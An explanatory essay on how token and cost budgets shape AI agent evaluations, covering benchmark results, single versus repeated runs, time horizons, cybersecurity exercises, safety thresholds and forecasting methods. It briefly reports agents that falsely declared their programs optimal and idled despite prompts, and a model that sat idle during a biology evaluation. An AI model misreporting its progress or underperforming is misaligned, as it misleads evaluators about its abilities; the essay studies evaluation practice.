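On shorter cybersecurity tasks of average difficulty, reach rose by an estimated 49 percentage points and reliability by 22 between the oldest and newest models. The newest model needed about a quarter as many output tokens as the oldest. This comparison includes different tasks for different models, but on the tasks that every model could solve, the newest still needed about 60% fewer tokens than the oldest. On FrontierMath, reach and reliability each rose by about 60 points, with no clear change in efficiency. On SWE-Bench Pro, reach rose by less than four points.

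Newer models don't always gain more from each doubling of the token budget. Once models had started to solve tasks, the newer ones improved faster with extra tokens on FrontierMath, TerminalBench and the cybersecurity tasks, but the other three benchmarks in that comparison showed little or no such trend. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from MIRI, a research institute concerned with AI risk, also found no consistent change in the gain per token. The largest useful budget grew over time, but performance eventually levelled off for models from every period studied. AISI reports that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark.

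### One long attempt or ten shorter ones

A tester with 10 million tokens per task can use them for one run or for ten independent runs of 1 million each. McFadyen and colleagues compared these options at each benchmark's enlarged budget, counting a task as solved if any run succeeded. The last column shows the total budget at which ten runs began to do better than one.

| Benchmark | One run | Ten runs | Total tokens at which ten runs became better |
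|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9–10 million |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% | about 219,000 |
| TerminalBench | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5–10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23–30 million |
| HealthBench Hard | 50.1% | 78.4% | about 23,000 |

Separate attempts helped most on the two question-answering benchmarks, where a model can give a complete answer in relatively few tokens. On the other benchmarks, each run needed a large budget to succeed.

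The comparison gives one run and ten runs the same token limit. Without feedback, however, 98% of runs on Humanity's Last Exam and all runs on HealthBench ended because the model was repeating itself, not because it had run out of tokens. Ten runs may therefore have used several times as many tokens as one, and part of their advantage may come from avoiding this early stop.

Grading errors may also inflate the gain on HealthBench. A language model scored each answer, and a score of 0.38 or more counted as a success. The differences between its scores and those of two stronger graders had a standard deviation of 0.24. The errors were as often too high as too low, so McFadyen and colleagues argue that they cancel out. They do in an average, but not when only the best of ten attempts counts. If the errors were independent, an answer that deserved 0.30 would pass 37% of the time, and at least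 one of ten such answers would pass 99% of the time. The real effect is smaller because the errors tended to affect the same questions, but this benchmark is still weak evidence for the value of separate attempts. The grader for Humanity's Last Exam was much more reliable, accepting only one of 2,186 incorrect answers.

The advantage of ten runs over a single long run was smaller for newer models. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 all solved more tasks with the single long run.

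Repeated attempts follow different mathematics from a longer run. If each attempt has an independent chance p of success, the chance that k attempts all fail is (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) confirmed this for individual problems but found that averages over many problems improve much more slowly, following a power law. This can happen when some problems are far harder than others. If the values of p are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the average failure rate after k attempts is 1 / (k + 1). After ten attempts, 9% of problems remain unsolved on average, although a problem with p = 0.5 has only a 0.1% chance of remaining unsolved.

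*Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, by Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues, found that the number of tokens a single long run needs to solve a given task tends to vary little on a logarithmic scale. The chance of solving that task therefore rises steeply over a narrow range of token budgets. Ten runs that all stop below this range will almost certainly fail, while one run with their combined budget may succeed. Averaged over many tasks with different requirements, the steep curves form a smooth, nearly straight line on a logarithmic scale.

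Studies from late 2026 confirm that whether one long run or several shorter runs works better depends on the task and the model. In *Infrathon* (2026), agents optimise the software that AI systems run on. Given equal processor time, one long run beat the best of two or four shorter runs in nine of 12 comparisons, including all four on whole systems. On small individual routines, the best of four short runs did about as well as the long one. OpenAI's Astra did better with a long run on all six tasks, but Anthropic's Claude did so on only three. The ranking of the models also changed with the time allowed.

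*Stateless Language Agents* (2026) found that agents doing automated research at first improved faster than repeated independent sampling, but fell behind it as their sessions grew longer. In one test, agents kept reporting that their programs were optimal and then waited, even after prompts to continue. Restarting them didn't help, because they resumed the same conversation in which they had decided to stop. With a fixed budget, several shorter sessions could therefore do better than one long one.

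### Cybersecurity scores at larger budgets

AISI tested models on short, self-contained cybersecurity tasks with up to 50 million tokens per attempt. Each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. About 8% of the tasks took more than 10 million tokens to solve. Models released before November 2025 gained less from the larger budgets.

On a longer exercise with 32 steps, AISI found gains of up to 59% when the budget rose from 10 million to 100 million tokens. Performance did not level off for any of the seven models tested. At 10 million tokens, GPT-4o, released in August 2024, completed an average of 1.7 steps, while Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, completed 9.8.

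When McFadyen and colleagues included later models, they found two flat curves on the same exercise. Claude Sonnet 4.5 levelled off at a low score, probably because it couldn't do the remaining steps. Claude Mythos Preview levelled off after completing most of them. A flat curve can therefore come from a model that has reached its limit or from a test with little left to solve.

### Longer tasks need more tokens

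For 211 software tasks and 78 cybersecurity tasks, AISI compared the time a skilled person needs with the fewest tokens that any tested agent had used to succeed. The results roughly follow a power law,

tokens = c × t^a

where t is the human time, c is a constant and a is between about 0.7 and 1.0. If a is 1, a task that takes a person twice as long requires twice as many tokens. If a is 0.7, it requires about 62% more. Individual tasks vary a great deal around this trend.

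AISI illustrates the relationship with thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour and billions for a week. These figures are too imprecise for choosing a token budget because they rise much faster than the fitted formula. With an exponent of 1, a one-hour task should require 60 times as many tokens as a one-minute task, not about a thousand times as many.

A rising token count may mean that agents are taking on longer tasks rather than using more computation for the same work. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates these two causes. If an agent uses 2 million tokens on a task that takes a person one hour and 20 million on a task that takes ten, it uses the same number of tokens per hour of human work. The longer task costs more in total, but no more relative to paying a person to do it.

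### How a token limit shortens the time horizon

If longer tasks need more tokens, a fixed limit cuts off the longest ones first. With a limit of K tokens, the longest task an agent can finish is

t_max = (K / c)^(1/a)

Suppose a one-hour task needs 1 million tokens and token use grows in proportion to task length. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens, an agent can complete tasks of up to two and a half hours, but it will fail every eight-hour task, even those it could complete with more tokens. An evaluator who calculates a time horizon from these results will find a sharp drop in success after two and a half hours and may attribute it to the model's ability instead of the token limit.

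With a limit of 2.5 million tokens, GPT-5.5 succeeded on every attempt at five of the six AISI tasks estimated to take a human expert more than eight hours. When AISI removed the limit, the model also solved the sixth on every attempt.

*More compute, more capability* reports horizons at 80% success. Raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened one recent model's horizon from about 40 minutes to four hours, and the best models' from about two hours to 14. If running out of tokens were the only cause of failure, the formula predicts that this 20-fold increase would lengthen the horizon 20-fold when a is 1, and 72-fold when a is 0.7. The actual increases were six- and sevenfold, so the models must also fail for other reasons. The 14-hour figure is an extrapolation, because the longest task in AISI's set takes 12 hours.

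More efficient models can also finish long tasks within a small budget. Claude Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt with 2.5 million tokens. The number of tokens needed for an hour of human work therefore varies between models, and an estimate based on older models may be too high for newer ones.

The token limit also affects the measured speed of progress, because newer models usually gain more from a larger budget. For models released over the past year, AISI found a trend about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. If the horizon doubled every 4.8 months at the smaller budget, it would double every three months at the larger one.

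Without the limit, AISI's best models solve so many of the tasks that AISI can't calculate a time horizon for them. Draws cause the same ceiling effect in chess. In July 2026, AISI still used 2.5 million tokens per attempt to compare open models, whose weights are publicly available, with closed ones. GLM-5.2, an open model, performed about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. That four-month gap could be different at 50 million tokens.

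### Unequal budgets for people and agents

Comparisons between agents and people also depend on how much time and money each is allowed. joelbkr's *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher* gives the example of PaperBench, a 2025 benchmark that asks agents to reproduce AI research papers. The best of three attempts by machine-learning PhDs scored about twice as high as the best agent, but the PhDs had four times as long. Agents of that period stopped improving after a few hours, so the difference in time mattered little for them, but newer agents could probably use the extra time. On WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems, agents spend at most a few dollars per run on tasks that would take hundreds of dollars' worth of human work.

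When AI agents and people are given equal budgets, agents have tended to do better on small budgets and worse on large ones, so the result can depend on the budget chosen. For the NanoGPT speedrun, METR estimated that each 1% reduction in training time takes about $2,500 of human work. Agents improved faster at first but soon slowed down. People became the better investment at budgets between zero and about $3,000, depending on the model. These thresholds are uncertain because the human cost is a rough estimate based mainly on interviews with two frequent contributors.

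## How to choose and report the budget of a test

The right budget for a test depends on what people want to learn from it. A player who will give an engine three minutes a move needs results at about three minutes, while someone planning two-day searches needs the longest test available. Evaluators of AI agents usually want to know how well an agent works at a price ordinary users pay, how much a well-funded user could get from it, or how far newer models have improved on older ones.

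For ordinary use, testers should set the budget near what users spend. METR advises counting all costs, including any experiments the agent runs, and telling the agent its budget and scoring rule in advance. It also describes dividing the cost of an attempt by its chance of success. An agent that costs $2 per attempt and succeeds 40% of the time costs $5 per success. If a larger budget raises the cost to $6 and the success rate to 60%, each success costs $10. The smaller budget is better if the user can recognise a failure and try again, but the larger one may be better if failures are costly or hard to notice.

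To find the most that a well-funded user could obtain from a system, testers should keep raising the budget until extra spending adds little. Some scores are still rising at the largest affordable budget. In those cases, the tester must choose the largest budget that a real user might pay for and report the score as a minimum.

Measuring progress requires giving every generation of models the same budget. A low budget helps by keeping the best models from solving nearly every task, so AISI allows only 2.5 million tokens per task when it tracks cybersecurity skills. It acknowledges that this limit understates what models can do. A low budget also makes progress look slower, because newer models usually gain more from extra tokens.

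### What to report

McFadyen and colleagues recommend that evaluators report performance over a range of budgets, describe and justify the other rules of the test, and compare generations at matched budgets over a wide range. Results at low budgets also matter because they show what people with little money could do with a model, including those who want to misuse it.

A test's other rules include how often an agent may submit an answer, whether it learns if the answer is correct, and whether it gets one long attempt or several short ones. Telling the agent whether its answer is correct is realistic only if users could check the answer themselves.

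AISI now tests leading models at several budgets and reports reach and reliability at each. It is also trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether a model's reach has stopped rising. A failure below such a budget is weak evidence that the model lacks the ability.

Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, also proposes plotting performance against compute. In *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, a talk at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, he argues that single scores obscure trends in both capability and safety. He also proposes updating preparedness frameworks, the policies developers use to manage severe risks, to account for realistic high-compute use.

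Which model looks better can depend on the unit used to measure the budget. Suppose models X and Y each solve half of a set of tasks. X uses 2 million tokens per task at $2 per million and takes an hour, while Y uses 1 million at $10 per million and takes 20 minutes. X uses twice as many tokens and takes three times as long, but it costs $4 per task instead of $10. Dollars suit decisions about what to buy and estimates of what an attack would cost, while clock time suits work with a deadline. Running ten attempts at once multiplies the cost but not the time. Tokens are most useful for comparing runs of the same model. If testers record all three, readers can choose the unit that fits their question.

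A budget reported in dollars can still leave out spending on paid tools. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) included what agents spent on search and lookup tools while investigating cyberattacks, and in several runs this was a significant part of the total cost. The highest-scoring model, Claude Opus 4.8, used about a tenth as many tokens as the DeepSeek models.

### Telling a plateau from a cut-off

A model's score may stop rising because more computation no longer helps, or the test may have stopped the model while it was still making progress. McFadyen and colleagues check for this by estimating the slope of the budget curve at the cap, the largest budget tested:

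g = (y(cap) − y(cap/2)) / log10(2)

Here y is the score in percentage points. Dividing the gain from one doubling by log10(2), or about 0.30, gives the gain per tenfold increase.

Suppose model A scores 48% with 5 million tokens and 51% with 10 million. Its slope is 3 / log10(2), or about 10 points per tenfold increase in tokens, so the test ended too early to show its limit. Model B goes from 60.0% to 60.2% over the same range, a slope of about 0.7. McFadyen and colleagues treat any slope below 1 as weak remaining growth, so B's curve counts as flat.

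That threshold is very strict for the usual sample sizes. Each of their FrontierMath curves comes from only 60 runs, so a single run that first succeeds in the second half of the budget raises the score by 1.7 points and gives a slope of 5.5. With 500 runs, a curve still counts as flat after one late success but not after two. Even if none of the 500 runs succeeds late, the true gain from the last doubling could be as high as 0.6 points at 95% confidence, which is a slope of 2. A tester would need about 1,000 independent runs without a late success to show that the slope is below 1. Evaluators should therefore report the number of late successes along with the slope.

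The slope can also miss a sudden improvement just beyond the cap. No model that AISI tested could complete "The Last Ones", its 32-step exercise in attacking a simulated company network, with fewer than 30 million tokens. A tester who counted only full completions at 10 million and 20 million tokens would have recorded 0% both times and a slope of zero, though counting completed steps would have shown the progress.

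Counting the runs that reached the cap also helps show how much a higher one could matter, because raising it can change only those runs. When McFadyen and colleagues told models whether each answer was correct, only 0.3% of runs on SWE-Bench Pro used up their tokens, so letting them continue could have added at most 0.3 points to the score. On TerminalBench, 13.2% ran out, so a higher cap could have raised the score much more. Most of the other unsuccessful runs ended because the model kept submitting essentially the same answer, so an agent designed to try something different might still have made use of more tokens.

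Other limits can be mistaken for a lack of ability. Endor Labs, which tests whether coding agents write secure software, found that Claude Fable 5 ran out of time on more tasks than any earlier combination of model and agent software, which lowered its score. McFadyen and colleagues avoided this problem by rerunning any attempt in which a single call to the model took more than 90 minutes.

Testers can plot score against budget without extra runs by working out what each completed run would have scored under a lower cap. *Beyond Success Rate* prefers this method because it compares the same model on the same run. However, it only works for budgets below the original cap. DeepSeek v4 Pro showed almost no gain from larger budgets on one benchmark, but its runs had a low cap, so the result is weak evidence of how it would perform with a higher one.

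Plotting scores against how much of the budget each run happened to use doesn't show how changing the budget would affect the score. In *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), coding agents that used more of their allowance scored higher, with a rank correlation of 0.55 even when the agent and model were the same. An agent may keep working because its search is going well, so the correlation doesn't show that making the others use more would improve their scores.

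### Safety thresholds and release decisions

A danger threshold defined by a score also needs to specify a budget, because a model that falls below the threshold at one budget may cross it at a larger one. Suppose a developer requires extra safeguards for any model that solves 60% of a set of hacking tasks. Model A scores 51% with 10 million tokens, so it doesn't require them. If it keeps gaining 10 points per tenfold increase in tokens, it will reach 60% at about 80 million. At $30 per million tokens, that raises the cost of a run from $300 to $2,400, which many attackers could afford.

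The budget matters most when a model is close to a threshold. In its September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judges, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 could help someone with basic training make a known chemical or biological weapon, but can't replace the rare experts needed to make new ones. The card's summary also reports that the new model matches or beats Fable 5 on agentic coding benchmarks at roughly half the cost per task.

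Anthropic's June *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 reports results by effort level, a setting that controls how much the model reasons. According to Digital Applied's (2026) summary of the card, Fable 5 scored about 11.5% on a set of hard coding tasks at low effort and 30.9% at maximum. GPT-5.5 stayed near 5–6% throughout, so the gap between the models was about four times as large at maximum effort as at low.

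Effort levels are a poor substitute for token counts, because "high" can mean different amounts of computation in different models. The highest level doesn't always give the best result. Anthropic corrected the June card to say that Fable 5 did best on Vending-Bench at high effort, not maximum. Testers who want to measure a model's best performance should therefore try several settings.

thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, raises this problem about a biology evaluation of Claude Opus 5. Anthropic judged that the model needed weaker safeguards than Fable, partly because it wasted effort checking its own work. In one 24-hour study that cost $10,000, it sat idle for eight hours. thezvi suspects that the effort level was too high and argues that a smart user would have stepped in. A poor result at a badly chosen setting is weak evidence that a model is safe.

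Some proposed thresholds limit the computation used to train a model, but a larger budget when the model is used can partly get around them. MIRI has proposed an international ban on training runs above 10^24 operations. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, by MIRI fellow Fernando Ruiloba Portilla, reports that models trained with about that much computation needed 1.6 million tokens to reach a score on the science benchmark GPQA Diamond that models with ten times the training computation reached with 111,300. That is about 14 times as many tokens, although the paper gives the exchange rate as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or 25-fold. Ruiloba Portilla still considers training limits useful because the gains from extra tokens eventually level off, but advises regulators to allow for those gains.

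### Projecting scores to larger budgets

If evaluators can't test at the budgets that matter, they could estimate the results from tests at smaller budgets. *Safety Evals Should Project Test-Time Compute* (Cerruti, 2026) proposes this for safety tests because attackers can try many versions of a prompt and use other models to improve them. AISI is working on similar forecasts for agents.

When attempts are independent, a forecast of how many tasks an agent will solve with more attempts depends on how its chance of success varies between tasks. Suppose an agent tries each of 1,000 tasks once and solves half. If it has a 50% chance on every task, ten attempts at each will solve about 99.9% of them. If it always solves the same half and never solves the rest, ten attempts will still solve only 50%. A tester can distinguish these cases by running a second attempt at each task, but not by adding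 more tasks with one attempt each, because the agent would still solve about half in either case.

Singh and Singh (2026) prove a general version of this in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*. The results of n attempts per task usually don't determine the success rate for more than n attempts, however many tasks a tester adds. Their example uses a public dataset with 10,000 attempts per problem. For Llama-3-70B on 128 mathematics problems, the results expected from 16 attempts per problem are compatible with anywhere from 0.003% to 7.6% of problems remaining unsolved after 1,000 attempts. With 64 attempts per problem, the range narrows to between 3.1% and 3.2%.

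A forecast can give a single figure by assuming how difficulty is distributed across problems. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, assume that the chances of success follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. They fit it to the number of successes on each problem and use more of their attempts on the hardest problems. Their forecasts were more accurate than those of earlier methods, which usually fitted a straight line on logarithmic scales.

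The assumption can still fail badly. When Singh and Singh applied the beta model to a set of school mathematics problems, it predicted that 0.001% would remain unsolved after 1,000 attempts, but the estimate from the full data is about 0.2%. Nearly all of that comes from one problem, which the tested model solved in only 13 of 10,000 attempts. Singh and Singh therefore recommend reporting direct measurements, the range of results compatible with them, and model-based forecasts separately.

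Kazdan and colleagues' method also assumes that attempts are independent, so it doesn't cover agents that use a large budget for one long run and learn from their mistakes during it, as many do.

### What large budgets cost

When each tenfold increase in budget adds the same number of points, steady gains require exponentially growing budgets. If model A's first 10 million tokens cost $300, the next 10 points will take a budget of $3,000 per run, and the 10 after that will take $30,000. If every run used its full budget, the cost of a 500-run test would rise from $150,000 to $1.5 million and then to $15 million. In a passage quoted in the newsletter Signal to Noise, Brown warns that measuring what a model can do with $1 million of inference might cost billions of dollars per release. At $1 million per run, 30 runs on each of 200 problems would cost $6 billion.

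*Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) estimates that a 100-million-token run of AISI's network exercise costs $3,000 with GPT-5.5 and $5,000 with Claude Mythos. These estimates are probably too high, because the paper applies one rate to every token, while providers usually charge less for input tokens than for output tokens.

Small samples are especially risky in safety tests. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) points out that seeing no successes doesn't mean the chance of success is zero. After ten runs with no successes, the chance could still be as high as 26% at 95% confidence. Showing that it is below 1% would take about 300 failures in a row, which would cost $0.9–1.5 million at these prices. Some testers also told Axios that they now get far less time to study models (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026). Testers can save money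 by running the whole test at a small budget and then extending only the runs that reach the cap.

The objection that nobody would really spend so much is a good reason to leave huge budgets out of a test of ordinary use, but a weaker one when the question is what an attacker could do. In AISI's tests, GPT-5.5 completed "The Last Ones" in three of ten attempts and Mythos Preview in six. If every attempt used its full budget at the prices above, a success would cost about $10,000 with GPT-5.5 and $8,300 with Mythos. AISI estimates that the exercise takes a human expert about 20 hours, so a success would cost $400–500 for each hour of expert work. The agent might not be cheaper than an expert at that price, but plenty of organisations could afford it.

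Prices are also falling fast. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on one index of benchmarks falls by a median of about 73-fold a year, though the rate varies widely with the score. At that rate, a $5,000 run would cost about $70 one year later. A budget that seems unrealistic when a developer releases a model may become ordinary while people are still using the model.

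### Two example reports

The following reports describe invented tests of a chess engine and an AI agent.

| | Engine A against engine B | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Which engine is stronger in fast games? | How many software tasks can the agent complete alone? |
| Budgets | 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 seconds per move, equal for both | 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 million tokens per task, measured within the same runs |
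| What the budget covers | The engine's own turns only | Everything the agent reads and writes |
| Hardware or settings | One thread of a named processor, 2 gigabytes of hash memory, no endgame tablebases | Named model version at high effort, no internet access, summary of earlier steps after 130,000 tokens; the agent knows its limit |
| Scoring rule | Elo lead over games from unbalanced openings, with each engine playing both colours | One submission, which ends the run and must pass hidden tests |
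| Sample | 2,000 openings and 4,000 games per budget | 100 tasks with five runs each |
| Result at half the cap | A leads by 52 points (±8) | 52% solved |
| Result at the cap | A leads by 40 points (±8) | 56% solved (at most ±10 points), 26% wrong, 18% out of tokens |
| Slope at the cap | −12 points per doubling (±11), or −40 per tenfold increase | +13 percentage points per tenfold increase, from 20 late successes |
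| Average cost | 64 minutes per game at the cap | $25 and 50 minutes per run |

The engine test supports the claim that A is stronger than B at 16 and 32 seconds per move, on this hardware and from these openings. A's lead also seems to be shrinking, but the last doubling of time could have reduced it by anywhere between 1 and 23 points. B would catch up after 40 more doublings at the slower rate, or fewer than two at the faster one. The test therefore gives no basis for choosing either engine for a 48-hour search, which is more than 12 doublings away.

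The agent test supports the claim that the agent solves about 56% of such tasks in one attempt, without feedback, when it can use 20 million tokens. A larger budget would probably raise the score, which was still rising at the cap. Extending the same runs could add at most 18 points, for a maximum of 74% on this sample, because the other failed runs had ended before the cap. That limit doesn't apply to an agent that can submit an answer, learn that it is wrong and try again.
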